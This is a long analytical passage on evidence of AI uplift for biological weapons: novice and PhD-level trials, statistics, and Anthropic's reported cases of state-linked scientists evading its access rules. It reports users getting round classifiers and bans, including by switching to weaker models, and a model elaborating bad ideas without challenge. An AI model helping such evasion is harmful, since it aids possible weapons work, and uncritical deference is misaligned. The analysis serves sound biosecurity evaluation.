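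Anthropic found uplift on a task closer to the real concern. In its 2025 trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans with a detailed scoring guide. People with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, received much higher scores and made far fewer mistakes that would have made the plan fail. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference, which Anthropic attributes to the weaker models of the time.

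The planning trial covers a whole project, while most benchmarks consist of separate questions, so it can show whether a model helps someone avoid a gap between steps that would make the project fail. But participants still produce only a document, and Anthropic itself calls such trials imperfect proxies because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

### Why models often do better without the beginner

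On most of the task sets, the best model alone beat the novices using models. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, an older set of practical biology questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. This seems odd, because a person could copy the model's answer.

The trouble is that a beginner often cannot tell which answers to copy. Let *m* be the chance that the model is right, *a* the chance that the person keeps a right answer, and *b* the chance that the person replaces a wrong answer with a right one. Their joint accuracy is

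*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

Suppose the model is right half the time and the person using it corrects 5% of its wrong answers, which is roughly how often novices were right with the internet alone. If the person also overrules more than 5% of the model's right answers, the pair does worse than the model alone.

The participants' behaviour fits this account. About 83% tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking helps only if the person can recognise an error, and the novices were poor judges of their own answers. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models scored about 45% on average and those without scored about 35%.

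The comparison is also a little unfair to the novices, who had to choose among stronger and weaker models without knowing in advance which would do best on each test. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which became available halfway through the study.

Novices with models did beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, scoring 27.8% to its 21.1%. Going by the formula, one reason may be that the average model got only 10.7% of these questions right, which left novices few right answers to throw away and many wrong ones to fix. But the result is poor evidence that beginners add something of their own, because a few participants found questions from the test posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

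Nearly 90% of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty with the safeguards, though this does not directly test how well the safeguards work.

### Why the laboratory results are weaker

Models multiplied success rates by about 3.5 on tasks done at a computer, while the pooled estimate for laboratory work was 1.4, with an upper limit of 2.6. The age of the models cannot explain this gap, because both main studies used models from the same period, including several of the same ones.

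The benchmark questions are part of the explanation. Hong and colleagues note that experts write them in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask. Benchmarks may also use unusually tidy evidence. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks with raw laboratory data, because charts and images chosen for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday work.

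The models' bad advice also helps explain the result, as the DNA task shows. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected models to help most with this task, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%. Instead, 18.4% of the internet group and 15.6% of the model group succeeded. The task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a collection, which people could do entirely on a computer. In the transcripts, models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

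The original analysis made these mistakes easy to underestimate, because it counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as having requested the right ones. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and found that many people had ordered both right and wrong pieces of DNA, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong combination and another four used an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, whose approach could have worked, 12 succeeded.

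On the original count, 12 successes out of 56 suggest that about 21% of people with a workable approach managed the hands-on part. On the new count, the figure is 41%. Poor advice therefore explains more of the failures than it first appeared to, and poor hands-on skill explains fewer. The 41% may be somewhat too high as an estimate for everyone, because people who solved the puzzle may also have been more careful in the laboratory. It also covers only the model group, so it doesn't measure uplift. Even so, the reanalysis changes what the trial implies about newer models, because better models can correct wrong advice much more easily than they can replace practice.

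Some help is also hard to give in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Models can process photographs, but 40% of the model group never uploaded one. Better use of the tools might have helped, although the trial offers little support for this. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture, but the amount of text people exchanged with models and the number of images they uploaded did not.

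As the weeks went by, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the first group's loss of confidence does not seem to be just a reaction to difficult work.

### How much of a barrier is inexperience?

In the internet group, 55.3% of the beginners learned to grow human cells to the required standard with no AI and no teacher. Hong and colleagues call this much higher than anticipated, although they had assumed 53% when planning the study. The result matters for the older argument about tacit skill because it shows that some skills reputed to need a mentor can be learned from videos, written instructions and repeated attempts.

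Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of weapons programmes suggests instead that tacit skill is a lasting obstacle. The trial partly supports both views. Five people without AI finished all three core tasks in eight weeks, so inexperience did not stop everyone. Yet more than nine in ten people in each group failed to do so, despite having a working laboratory, suitable materials and 156 hours to practise.

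Participants who passed all the core tasks had not shown that they could make a dangerous virus, because real work would be harder than the trial. They did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than carrying one product through the whole sequence. The team had also simplified some tasks, especially the one on DNA. After the trial, but before it knew who was in which group, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production.

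In other ways the trial may understate what a determined person could do. Participants could not study outside the sessions, and the trial ended after eight weeks. It also measured the average effect on people who had volunteered for a paid study, but an attack would need only one unusually capable and motivated person. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

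### After the trial

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, reported in a piece for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, that the result had led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Righetti thinks the internet group's success rate is also valuable, because experts had disagreed about how much beginners can do without a model. Knowing that rate will make it easier to interpret a future trial that finds, for example, a gain of 15 percentage points.

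Forecasters expect risk to rise proportionally less than uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is consistent with laboratory skill being one of several obstacles. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. This agreement is useful to policymakers, but it does not make the forecasts accurate.

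Trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running, and a company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti therefore suggests running a trial of several models about every six months and using the results to check whether the quicker benchmark tests can be trusted. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release. Developers of open-weight models cannot take back what people have already downloaded, so for them, results that arrive six months later may be too late.

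The trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for major biology benchmarks. Righetti puts the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. People qualified to run the trial were scarcer than money, and it needed four of them for more than a year. Other groups of users will be harder to study, including the trained specialists some critics consider the more important test.

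Righetti also warns that trials can underestimate models, because participants may be slow to learn how to use them and other companies may later build tools that make the models more useful. Righetti therefore wants developers to start work on safeguards, which can take months to build, without waiting for a trial to find a serious effect. Starting early also gives developers time to reduce how many legitimate scientific questions their models refuse.

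Active Site intends to repeat the trial as models improve. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described novice trials with more advanced models as future work, but they did test newer models on the problems that older ones had failed to solve. The 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and they handled badly written questions better. These improvements should help beginners in particular, but how many more of them would finish the work is unknown until someone runs the trial again.

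## Does a model help people with training?

By 2026, biologists with PhDs were writing much better laboratory protocols with an AI model than with the internet alone, though every protocol still contained errors that would have made it fail. Two studies from 2024, which used far weaker models, had found no clear effect. All of this evidence comes from written work, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a trial of how much a model helps trained biologists in a wet lab.

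### The case for testing trained people

A trained biologist can already run experiments, so they need less help than a beginner. They may be stuck on a single unfamiliar step, and a model's explanation may be enough to get them past it.

Trained people also ask more precise questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is right half the time. A beginner who keeps 85% of its right answers and corrects 5% of its wrong ones is right 45% of the time, which is worse than the 50% they would get by copying the model. A specialist who keeps 95% and corrects 30% is right 62.5% of the time.

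A trial with specialists also gives an earlier warning if they can exploit a model's new ability before beginners can. By the time beginners succeed, models may have been helping more capable people for years. Specialists have been linked to known cases of bioterrorism. Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist was a trained scientist, and US investigators concluded that a senior government biodefence researcher had sent the contaminated letters that killed five people in 2001.

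The usual reply is that trained people are few and that hardly any of them want to hurt anyone. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36 used a biological weapon. The expected number of successful attacks from a group is

*N* × *w* × *s*

where *N* is the number of people in the group, *w* is the share who would try and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If untrained people outnumber trained biologists by 1,500 to 1 and are equally likely to try, a biologist has to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed before the two groups pose the same risk.

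But this reply works only if beginners have some real chance of success, because a large population makes no difference when *s* is zero. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance from zero to 1 in 100,000 and a biologist's from 1% to 3%. For every biologist who would try, the 1,500 beginners add 0.015 expected successes and the biologist adds 0.02, so biologists contribute slightly more of the new risk. Nobody knows the true values, and a specialist might also build something worse. The number of beginners is a good reason to keep testing them, but it doesn't justify testing only them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats moderately resourced teams with expert backing as a separate threat from individuals and small groups with limited resources.

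### Two studies from 2024

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course, for *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Each person worked alone on five written tasks covering different stages of creating a biological threat. Specialists from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

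Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. Students with GPT-4 gained 0.25 and 0.41 points. GPT-4 did not make either group faster. OpenAI called the improvement in accuracy "at most a mild uplift". None of the differences was statistically significant after the company adjusted for the number of comparisons.

That adjustment was strict. It divides the usual 5% cut-off by the number of comparisons, and there were 50 (five measures on five tasks for two groups). If OpenAI counted all 50, the cut-off fell to 0.1%. With 25 people on each side, the study would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the benefit was at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large. Without the adjustment, about 0.7 would have been enough.

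OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. Walsh (2024) reports in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that critics of the study focused on the correction for testing several measures. Choosing a favourable measure after seeing the results would have been bad practice. But as OpenAI pointed out, standard methods guard against false alarms, and in a warning system missing a real danger may be worse. The study is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 helped experts somewhat, and no evidence that it was harmless.

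The experts' gain in accuracy was 3.5 times the students'. The study cannot show whether training caused the difference, because the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or technical error, compared with 1% of the experts'. The students were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

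RAND's study, by Mouton and colleagues, tested teams instead of individuals. Twelve teams of three had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. RAND aimed to give each team a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a model from summer 2023.

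Four biologists scored the plans for biological feasibility and four security specialists scored them for operational feasibility, both on a scale from 1 to 9. The overall score was the square root of the two scores multiplied together, which penalises a plan that is strong on one side and weak on the other. For example, a plan with scores of 8 and 2 gets 4, rather than the ordinary average of 5.

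Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52 (P = 0.64). No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, which began at 7. Because there were only four internet-only teams, the data are compatible with an effect from a model of anywhere between a loss of about 1.2 points and a gain of about 0.8. Some teams reported that their model refused so many questions that they went back to internet searches. The result is reasonable evidence that the public chatbots of 2023 did not transform this kind of planning, but it has little bearing on models from 2026.

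The results of three additional teams depended heavily on who was in them. Two teams knew little about biology or language models and, despite having a model, produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans. The third team knew language models well but had no background in biology, and it produced the best plan, with a score of 5.24. RAND credited the team's careful reading of scientific papers and found that the model had contributed little. The score is probably a little high, because only four experts marked the plan and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge what people can work out by their degrees.

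### Anthropic's trials with biologists

The best evidence of a benefit comes from Anthropic's system cards. The company had PhD-level biologists write a complete protocol for making a virus that is hard to produce but already described in the scientific literature. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the participants had no background in biological weapons or biodefence. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the original trial and its marking guide, which lists 18 critical failures, each enough to make the whole procedure fail.

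Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives the results for that model and two older ones. The internet-only scores for all three can be calculated from the ratios Anthropic published.

| Model | Mean score with model | Mean score with internet only | Ratio | Mean critical failures with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | About 0.31 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | About 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
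| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | About 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.64 | 0.37 | About 1.7 | 4.3 |

In the earlier trial, ten people used Opus 4.5 and 11 had only the internet. In the later trial, the 12 people who used Mythos Preview did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. Another ten people used Claude Opus 4.6 and averaged 6.6 critical failures, more than the Opus 4.5 group.

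Access to a model clearly helped, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. Mythos Preview has a lower ratio than Opus 4.5 even though its users made fewer critical errors. One reason may be that the Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the Mythos Preview participants had three. Another may be that the comparison group was small. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.12 (an invented but plausible figure), the true internet-only average could easily be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.47, which would put the Mythos Preview ratio anywhere from 1.4 to 2.4.

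No participant produced a protocol that would have worked. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and all but two participants wrote protocols with at least four. Anthropic adds that a large gap would remain between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out in the laboratory, because the work is hard even for experts.

Anthropic changed its standard for a worrying result between the two trials. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, it decided that a score more than twice the internet-only score, or an average below 4.5 critical failures, would be an important sign of rising capability. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the second condition. But by February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* was using a limit of 1.8, which Mythos Preview was far from meeting.

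There is a sensible case for the new limit. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 4.3 failures per protocol would leave less than 1% of protocols with none, while an average of 1.8 would leave about 15%. Anthropic had also said in November that its original thresholds were highly conservative and might change. But the calculation assumes a single attempt. In a real project, a trained person would run into some of these errors in the laboratory, go back to the model and try again, so a model that averaged well above 1.8 failures might still help substantially.

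Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times as an agent, with extra tools and no biologist. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the people using the model, and scored at least as well as the median participant. This counts against the idea that training lets people catch a model's mistakes. A general PhD in biology seems to have added little to a written protocol for this virus, and correcting the protocol may take much more specialised knowledge.

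### Plans for something new

The virus protocol had a published answer. To test open-ended planning instead, Anthropic gave ten PhD-level biologists up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Outside experts graded the plans and judged none to be both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. Even the highest-rated plans had technical gaps that specialists could identify.

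Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but does not report a group that worked without the model. The results can therefore show how good the plans were, and the graders could guess at the model's contribution, but nobody can calculate *p*₁ − *p*₀. Anthropic's other comparison is more worrying because it reports that experts, unlike the ten participants, could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. The remaining question for such people is how much time a model saves.

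Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists, including virologists and immunologists, to test Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant the model gave specific, usable information and saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, which meant using it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for rare insights from a world-leading expert. The specialists said the model could compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session.

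Several of them also thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this impression might come partly from people failing to recognise errors outside their own field. A virologist asking about engineering or weather, for example, may miss errors much as a beginner would.

The specialists' most common complaint was that Mythos Preview's answers favored complicated approaches over simple ones that would work. The answers also presented speculation as confidently as established fact and tended to elaborate on bad ideas without challenging them. The graders of the ten plans independently noticed this failure to challenge bad ideas, which makes it more credible than a single tester's impression. The failure also suggests that the model's value depends heavily on whether the person starts with a sound idea.

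Anthropic had relied on one expert for a similar two-day exercise with Opus 4.5. That expert found some of the model's ideas for enhanced threats credible, unlike those of earlier models, and Anthropic treated this as an early warning. The larger panel did not find that Mythos Preview could consistently go beyond the published literature. The two findings may both be right, because a model can produce credible ideas occasionally without doing so consistently, and one such idea may be enough for a specialist.

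### Later models and other companies

Anthropic's language became more cautious with later models. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed the model below its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models. Anthropic thought the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up people who already had the expertise.

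This uncertainty is hard to resolve with the evidence Anthropic has been using. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* ("CB" means chemical and biological), found that most of the company's case depended on the model's failures in tests by experts and non-experts. The model had fallen short in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. These qualities matter, but how a model is rated on them depends on who tests it and how hard they try.

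Other companies have published less of this kind of evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, listed a trial for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The Anthropic trial was the one on planning how to acquire a weapon, with eight to ten people per group. The comparison did not count OpenAI's 2024 study, presumably because it tested a much older model. The biology results that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 mainly measure how the model performs on its own, so they offer little to compare with Anthropic's trials.

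### Independence and access

Most of the graders in these trials worked outside the AI companies, but the companies commissioned the work. OpenAI used Gryphon Scientific, and Anthropic used Deloitte and other outside experts. As Walsh argues, a perceived conflict of interest will remain as long as developers fund studies of their own models. Blind grading reduces the problem, because graders cannot favour either group if they don't know which answers came from the one using the model. OpenAI reports that its expert graders were blinded, but Anthropic's accounts of its virus trials do not mention blinding.

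Independently funded researchers may have to test a model that refuses some of their requests. RAND had no model of its own to defend, but its teams lost time to refusals. OpenAI owned its model, so it could give its experts a version without refusals. Walsh notes that outside researchers do not automatically get such versions, and without them a trial may measure the safeguards as much as the model's knowledge. The obvious compromise is for a developer to supply the unrestricted model while someone else controls the design, marking and publication.

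Outsiders also cannot inspect most of the materials. OpenAI withheld its full task list and marking guide to avoid spreading dangerous information, and RAND did not name the models it used. Withholding these details is reasonable, but marking rules can change what a score means. In OpenAI's study, someone who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Walsh points out that a nearly complete answer could therefore score about as badly as an empty one. Anthropic's figures also vary between documents. It gave Opus 4.5 an average of 5.8 critical failures in one document and 5.6 in another, and gave Opus 4.6 an average of 5.6 in the *Risk Report* but 6.6 in the later card. Neither difference changes the conclusion that models helped, though the one for Opus 4.6 is at least two-thirds as large as the gap between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

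Experts judging new ideas can also disagree. When PhD-level participants wrote reports on novel biological workflows with Opus 4.6, some graders found some of the reports concerning, but no report concerned every grader. Whether the model looks safe or dangerous therefore depends on how many graders must find a report concerning before it counts.

### The missing laboratory trial

A written protocol is a better guide to what a trained person might do than a beginner, because the trained person already has some of the skills the protocol leaves out, but it is still a proxy. Anthropic says it cannot easily translate its results into real-world help over a months-long project, partly because experts disagree about how much tacit skill matters. Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit skill create a false sense of security. A laboratory trial with trained biologists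 would test this disagreement directly, since it could show whether a model helps people who have general laboratory skill but have never done the particular procedure.

The two published laboratory trials that compared people with and without a model, at Los Alamos and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, both recruited beginners. Los Alamos National Laboratory noted when it announced its work with OpenAI in 2024 that earlier experiments had focused on written tasks, and it presented help for non-experts as what still needed study. Anthropic says it has funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skills.

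Experts are scarce and differ greatly from one another, so random assignment to two small groups can easily produce an unfair comparison. A crossover trial would avoid some of this by having each person do two equally difficult tasks, one with a model and one without, with half the participants using the model first. Each person then serves as their own comparison. If *ρ* is the correlation between a person's two scores, the number of participants needed is

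(1 − *ρ*) ÷ 2

times the number for a trial with two separate groups. With a correlation of 0.7, 20 people in a crossover trial would give about as much precision as 133 people in an ordinary one. Researchers could also measure the time taken, which may reveal more than the success rate when most participants would finish eventually.

In this design, people who use the model first may learn something that helps them on the second task, which would hide part of the benefit. The tasks must be harmless, similar in difficulty and hard enough that experienced biologists sometimes fail. Keeping the trial small also means fewer people learn about biological threats, which is partly why OpenAI limited its 2024 study of dangerous tasks to 100 people.

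## What misuse has been seen in real use?

Uplift trials recruit their participants, so they cannot show whether anyone outside a study wants AI help with biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could serve either medicine or weapons. In all five, the scientists had got round the company's rules on where people may use its models, and some had military or state connections. Anthropic did not find that any of them was making a weapon.

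### The five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, most of it unrelated to biology. Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company of any kind had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. Earlier evidence of possible misuse had come from academics, governments, international organisations and journalists.

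All five cases involved working scientists with dual-use projects. They hid their locations, and some also obscured what they were working on. Anthropic did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries because it does not assert that they meant harm, and naming them could put them at risk.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made a virus more dangerous, though similar research can contribute to vaccines. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. This led Anthropic to investigate further, and it found dozens of life scientists accessing its models from countries it does not serve. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions.

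The project continued after the request was blocked. Anthropic banned the accounts and told government authorities and the other affected AI companies, but the people behind the accounts regained access within days. Claude later helped edit the project's research outputs, which Anthropic took as a sign that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that Anthropic had blocked all the researchers' attempts, which is true of the original request but not of the later editing.

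In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all of it took place on two of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited and mainly clerical. But Claude also helped plan the study and interpret and prioritise experiments, which is more than clerical work even if a weak model does it badly.

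The company's account also leaves it unclear how far this project had got. The company describes a research plan in its very early phases, yet treats the case as evidence of active laboratory programmes, partly because labels and descriptions in the researcher's data suggested that the group had the relevant materials. That makes the project more serious than a plan with no laboratory behind it, but it doesn't show which experiments anyone had carried out.

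In the third project, a user had Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft a complete grant application for a state-associated infectious disease laboratory in about an hour. The draft included the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plan and contingency plans. The classifiers did not block it because its stated focus was on weakening a virus. Anthropic included the case because the same knowledge could help someone trying to strengthen a virus.

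The last two cases involved researchers in state-supported programmes who were working on molecules that could become medicines or poisons. Both described largely medical goals. One told Claude to be vague in progress reports about what some of the materials were. The classifiers let most of this work through by design. They are meant to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were specialists working on new compounds. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot be the only safeguard for such research.

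Anthropic banned the last two users for breaking its rules on location, so the bans are not findings of biological misuse. Claude had already done much of the work before the bans. According to the subtitle of Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, the company "blocked five concerning chats", but in three of the five cases the safeguards allowed the research to continue until the company closed the accounts.

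### The 30-day sweep

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 biology research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

The sweep puts the five cases in context, because Anthropic selected its 35 or so efforts by who was behind them, not by how alarming they looked. It suggests that scientists at these institutions do not mostly use Claude for worrying research, though someone who read only the five cases might think so. McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, missed this distinction and described all the efforts as having potentially concerning activity.

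The sweep cannot show how common misuse is. As Gounder points out, Anthropic did not say how many of the efforts had notable dual-use potential or identify any of them. It also did not disclose how many accounts it searched or how it linked them to institutions. A scientist who hid their link to an institution well would not appear in the results.

If *d* is the share of such efforts that the search could detect, the true number is about 35 ÷ *d*. That would be 70 if the search caught half of them and 350 if it caught a tenth. Nobody outside the company can estimate *d*, and the company may not know it either. Researchers with something to hide also have more reason to be careful, so the share of worrying projects could be higher among all such efforts than among the 35 detected.

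### Reading intent from a conversation

None of the five scientists told Claude that they wanted to hurt people. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, discussed the first case in the New York Times story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. He said the company did not know whether anyone intended to turn the research into a weapon, but called such work at a military institution concerning.

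Anthropic argues that a lack of stated malice is not very reassuring. People who announce a harmful aim are probably not sophisticated, whereas a capable group can present each request as ordinary science. Its researchers may not know the aim themselves. Most of the scientists in the Soviet Biopreparat network, for example, believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

The argument is a sound warning. But if an openly harmful request is evidence of a threat, and a clever adversary would send an innocent-looking one, then nothing in a conversation can clear the person who wrote it, and investigators need evidence from elsewhere. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that judging whether research belongs to a weapons programme would require looking at the scientist's publications, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and any other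 evidence that the country has an active programme.

The most obvious warning sign in these cases is that the scientists hid their location. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, helps to show how much this is worth:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × (*w* ÷ *o*)

Here, "the odds" means the odds that a user works for a weapons programme, *w* is the share of weapons researchers who show the sign, and *o* is the share of ordinary researchers who show it. Anyone who uses Claude in a country where Anthropic does not offer it has to get round the restriction, so *w* and *o* are both close to 100% among users there. Learning that a user got round the restriction therefore barely changes the odds.

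An expert in AI and biosecurity who spoke to Gounder anonymously similarly said the cases are compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the help that their American and European colleagues already have. Koblentz thought the evasion could reflect a wish for secrecy, which can indicate a weapons programme, or could simply come from scientists looking for the best tools for their research and careers.

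A military connection may be more informative, but it is not decisive by itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that one user in 1,000 works for a weapons programme, and that these users are five times as likely as others to have links to a military institute. The probability that a user with such a link works for a weapons programme is then about one in 200. Koblentz notes that the US military also conducts and sponsors research on infectious diseases that threaten its troops, and that everything Anthropic discussed in its virus cases is already a public health problem somewhere.

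The request for vague progress reports is also ambiguous. It could be an attempt to conceal dangerous work, but the vagueness was for the reports' readers, and Claude needed enough information about the materials to obscure them. Scientists also omit details from documents for ordinary reasons, such as commercial confidentiality or fear that a rival will publish first.

A company can still reasonably ban a user on evidence that would be far too weak for an accusation. If a mistaken ban inconveniences a scientist and a missed weapons project could kill many people, even a one in 200 chance that the user is working on a weapon may justify a ban. Volz reports that Anthropic erred on the side of caution for this reason, so the ban does not establish that the scientist was doing anything wrong.

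### What the cases can prove

The cases are good evidence of demand, which no benchmark or trial could have established. Scientists doing sensitive research broke the rules to get American models, and in the first case they kept coming back. This suggests that they found the models useful, but they may have valued Claude mainly for help with English, statistics or paperwork.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, by its biological policy director, David Stiefel, says there is now clear evidence that some actors will try to misuse AI. That is plainly true of the hackers and fraudsters elsewhere in Anthropic's report. It is less clear for biology, where Anthropic established only that users had broken its rules, which does not show that they wanted a weapon. Stiefel's advice neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact to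 them fits the biological cases better than his claim of clear evidence does.

The cases also do not measure uplift, which would require knowing how the same scientists would have done without Claude. All of them were already trained and had institutional support. The closest thing to a measurement is that the third grant application took an hour to draft. A scientist might need weeks to write one unaided, so the time saved could be large, but nobody has reported whether the application was good or won funding. Even if it won funding, the experiments could fail.

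Anthropic likewise does not see the cases as a sign that a biological threat aided by Claude is imminent. It sees them as evidence of significant dual-use research by state-linked groups that routinely evade its controls. Claude's contribution ranged from organising documents to speeding up real research.

None of the five cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The stronger restrictions on those models may have kept such users away, or Anthropic may have failed to notice them. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how much the best models of late 2026 would help such users.

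Anthropic's cases involve skilled people, which complicates the usual picture of who is dangerous. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed over 100 national security specialists. Seventy per cent thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years, and the specialists saw help for less-skilled people and states as the chief threat. They may still be right, because Anthropic chose unusual cases and a beginner's blunt request is easier to refuse. But a company watching only for beginners would have missed most of what Anthropic found.

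### Alarm, caution and doubt

Two outside readers who saw the report before its release drew stronger conclusions than Anthropic did. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said it supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

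Weber also argued that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons. If he is right, state-linked scientists in those countries warrant more initial suspicion, but that does not connect these particular scientists to a weapons programme, and Anthropic has not said which countries they were in. Koblentz told Gounder that treating the cases as evidence of a secret programme would be a leap. His reading is closer than Weber's to what Anthropic published.

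News coverage sometimes hid this disagreement, and small changes in wording can make a plausible public health project in dual-use research sound like a plot. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO opened by attributing research that could have led to biological weapons to "bad actors", a description that Anthropic avoided for the five scientists. Gounder's summary of the third case said the research was meant to make a virus more dangerous, when the grant application was for research on weakening it.

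Readers also have to rely on a company's account of its own users. Anthropic sells the models, decides which conversations to investigate and benefits from looking vigilant. The report also supports the tighter restrictions the company had already placed on its newest models. *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision.’* (Small, 2026) describes critics who dismissed the company's warnings about Claude Mythos that April as a marketing ploy. Independent security researchers had also disputed an earlier Anthropic report on an automated cyberattack, according to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*. Neither dispute was about biology, but both are reasons to want outside confirmation.

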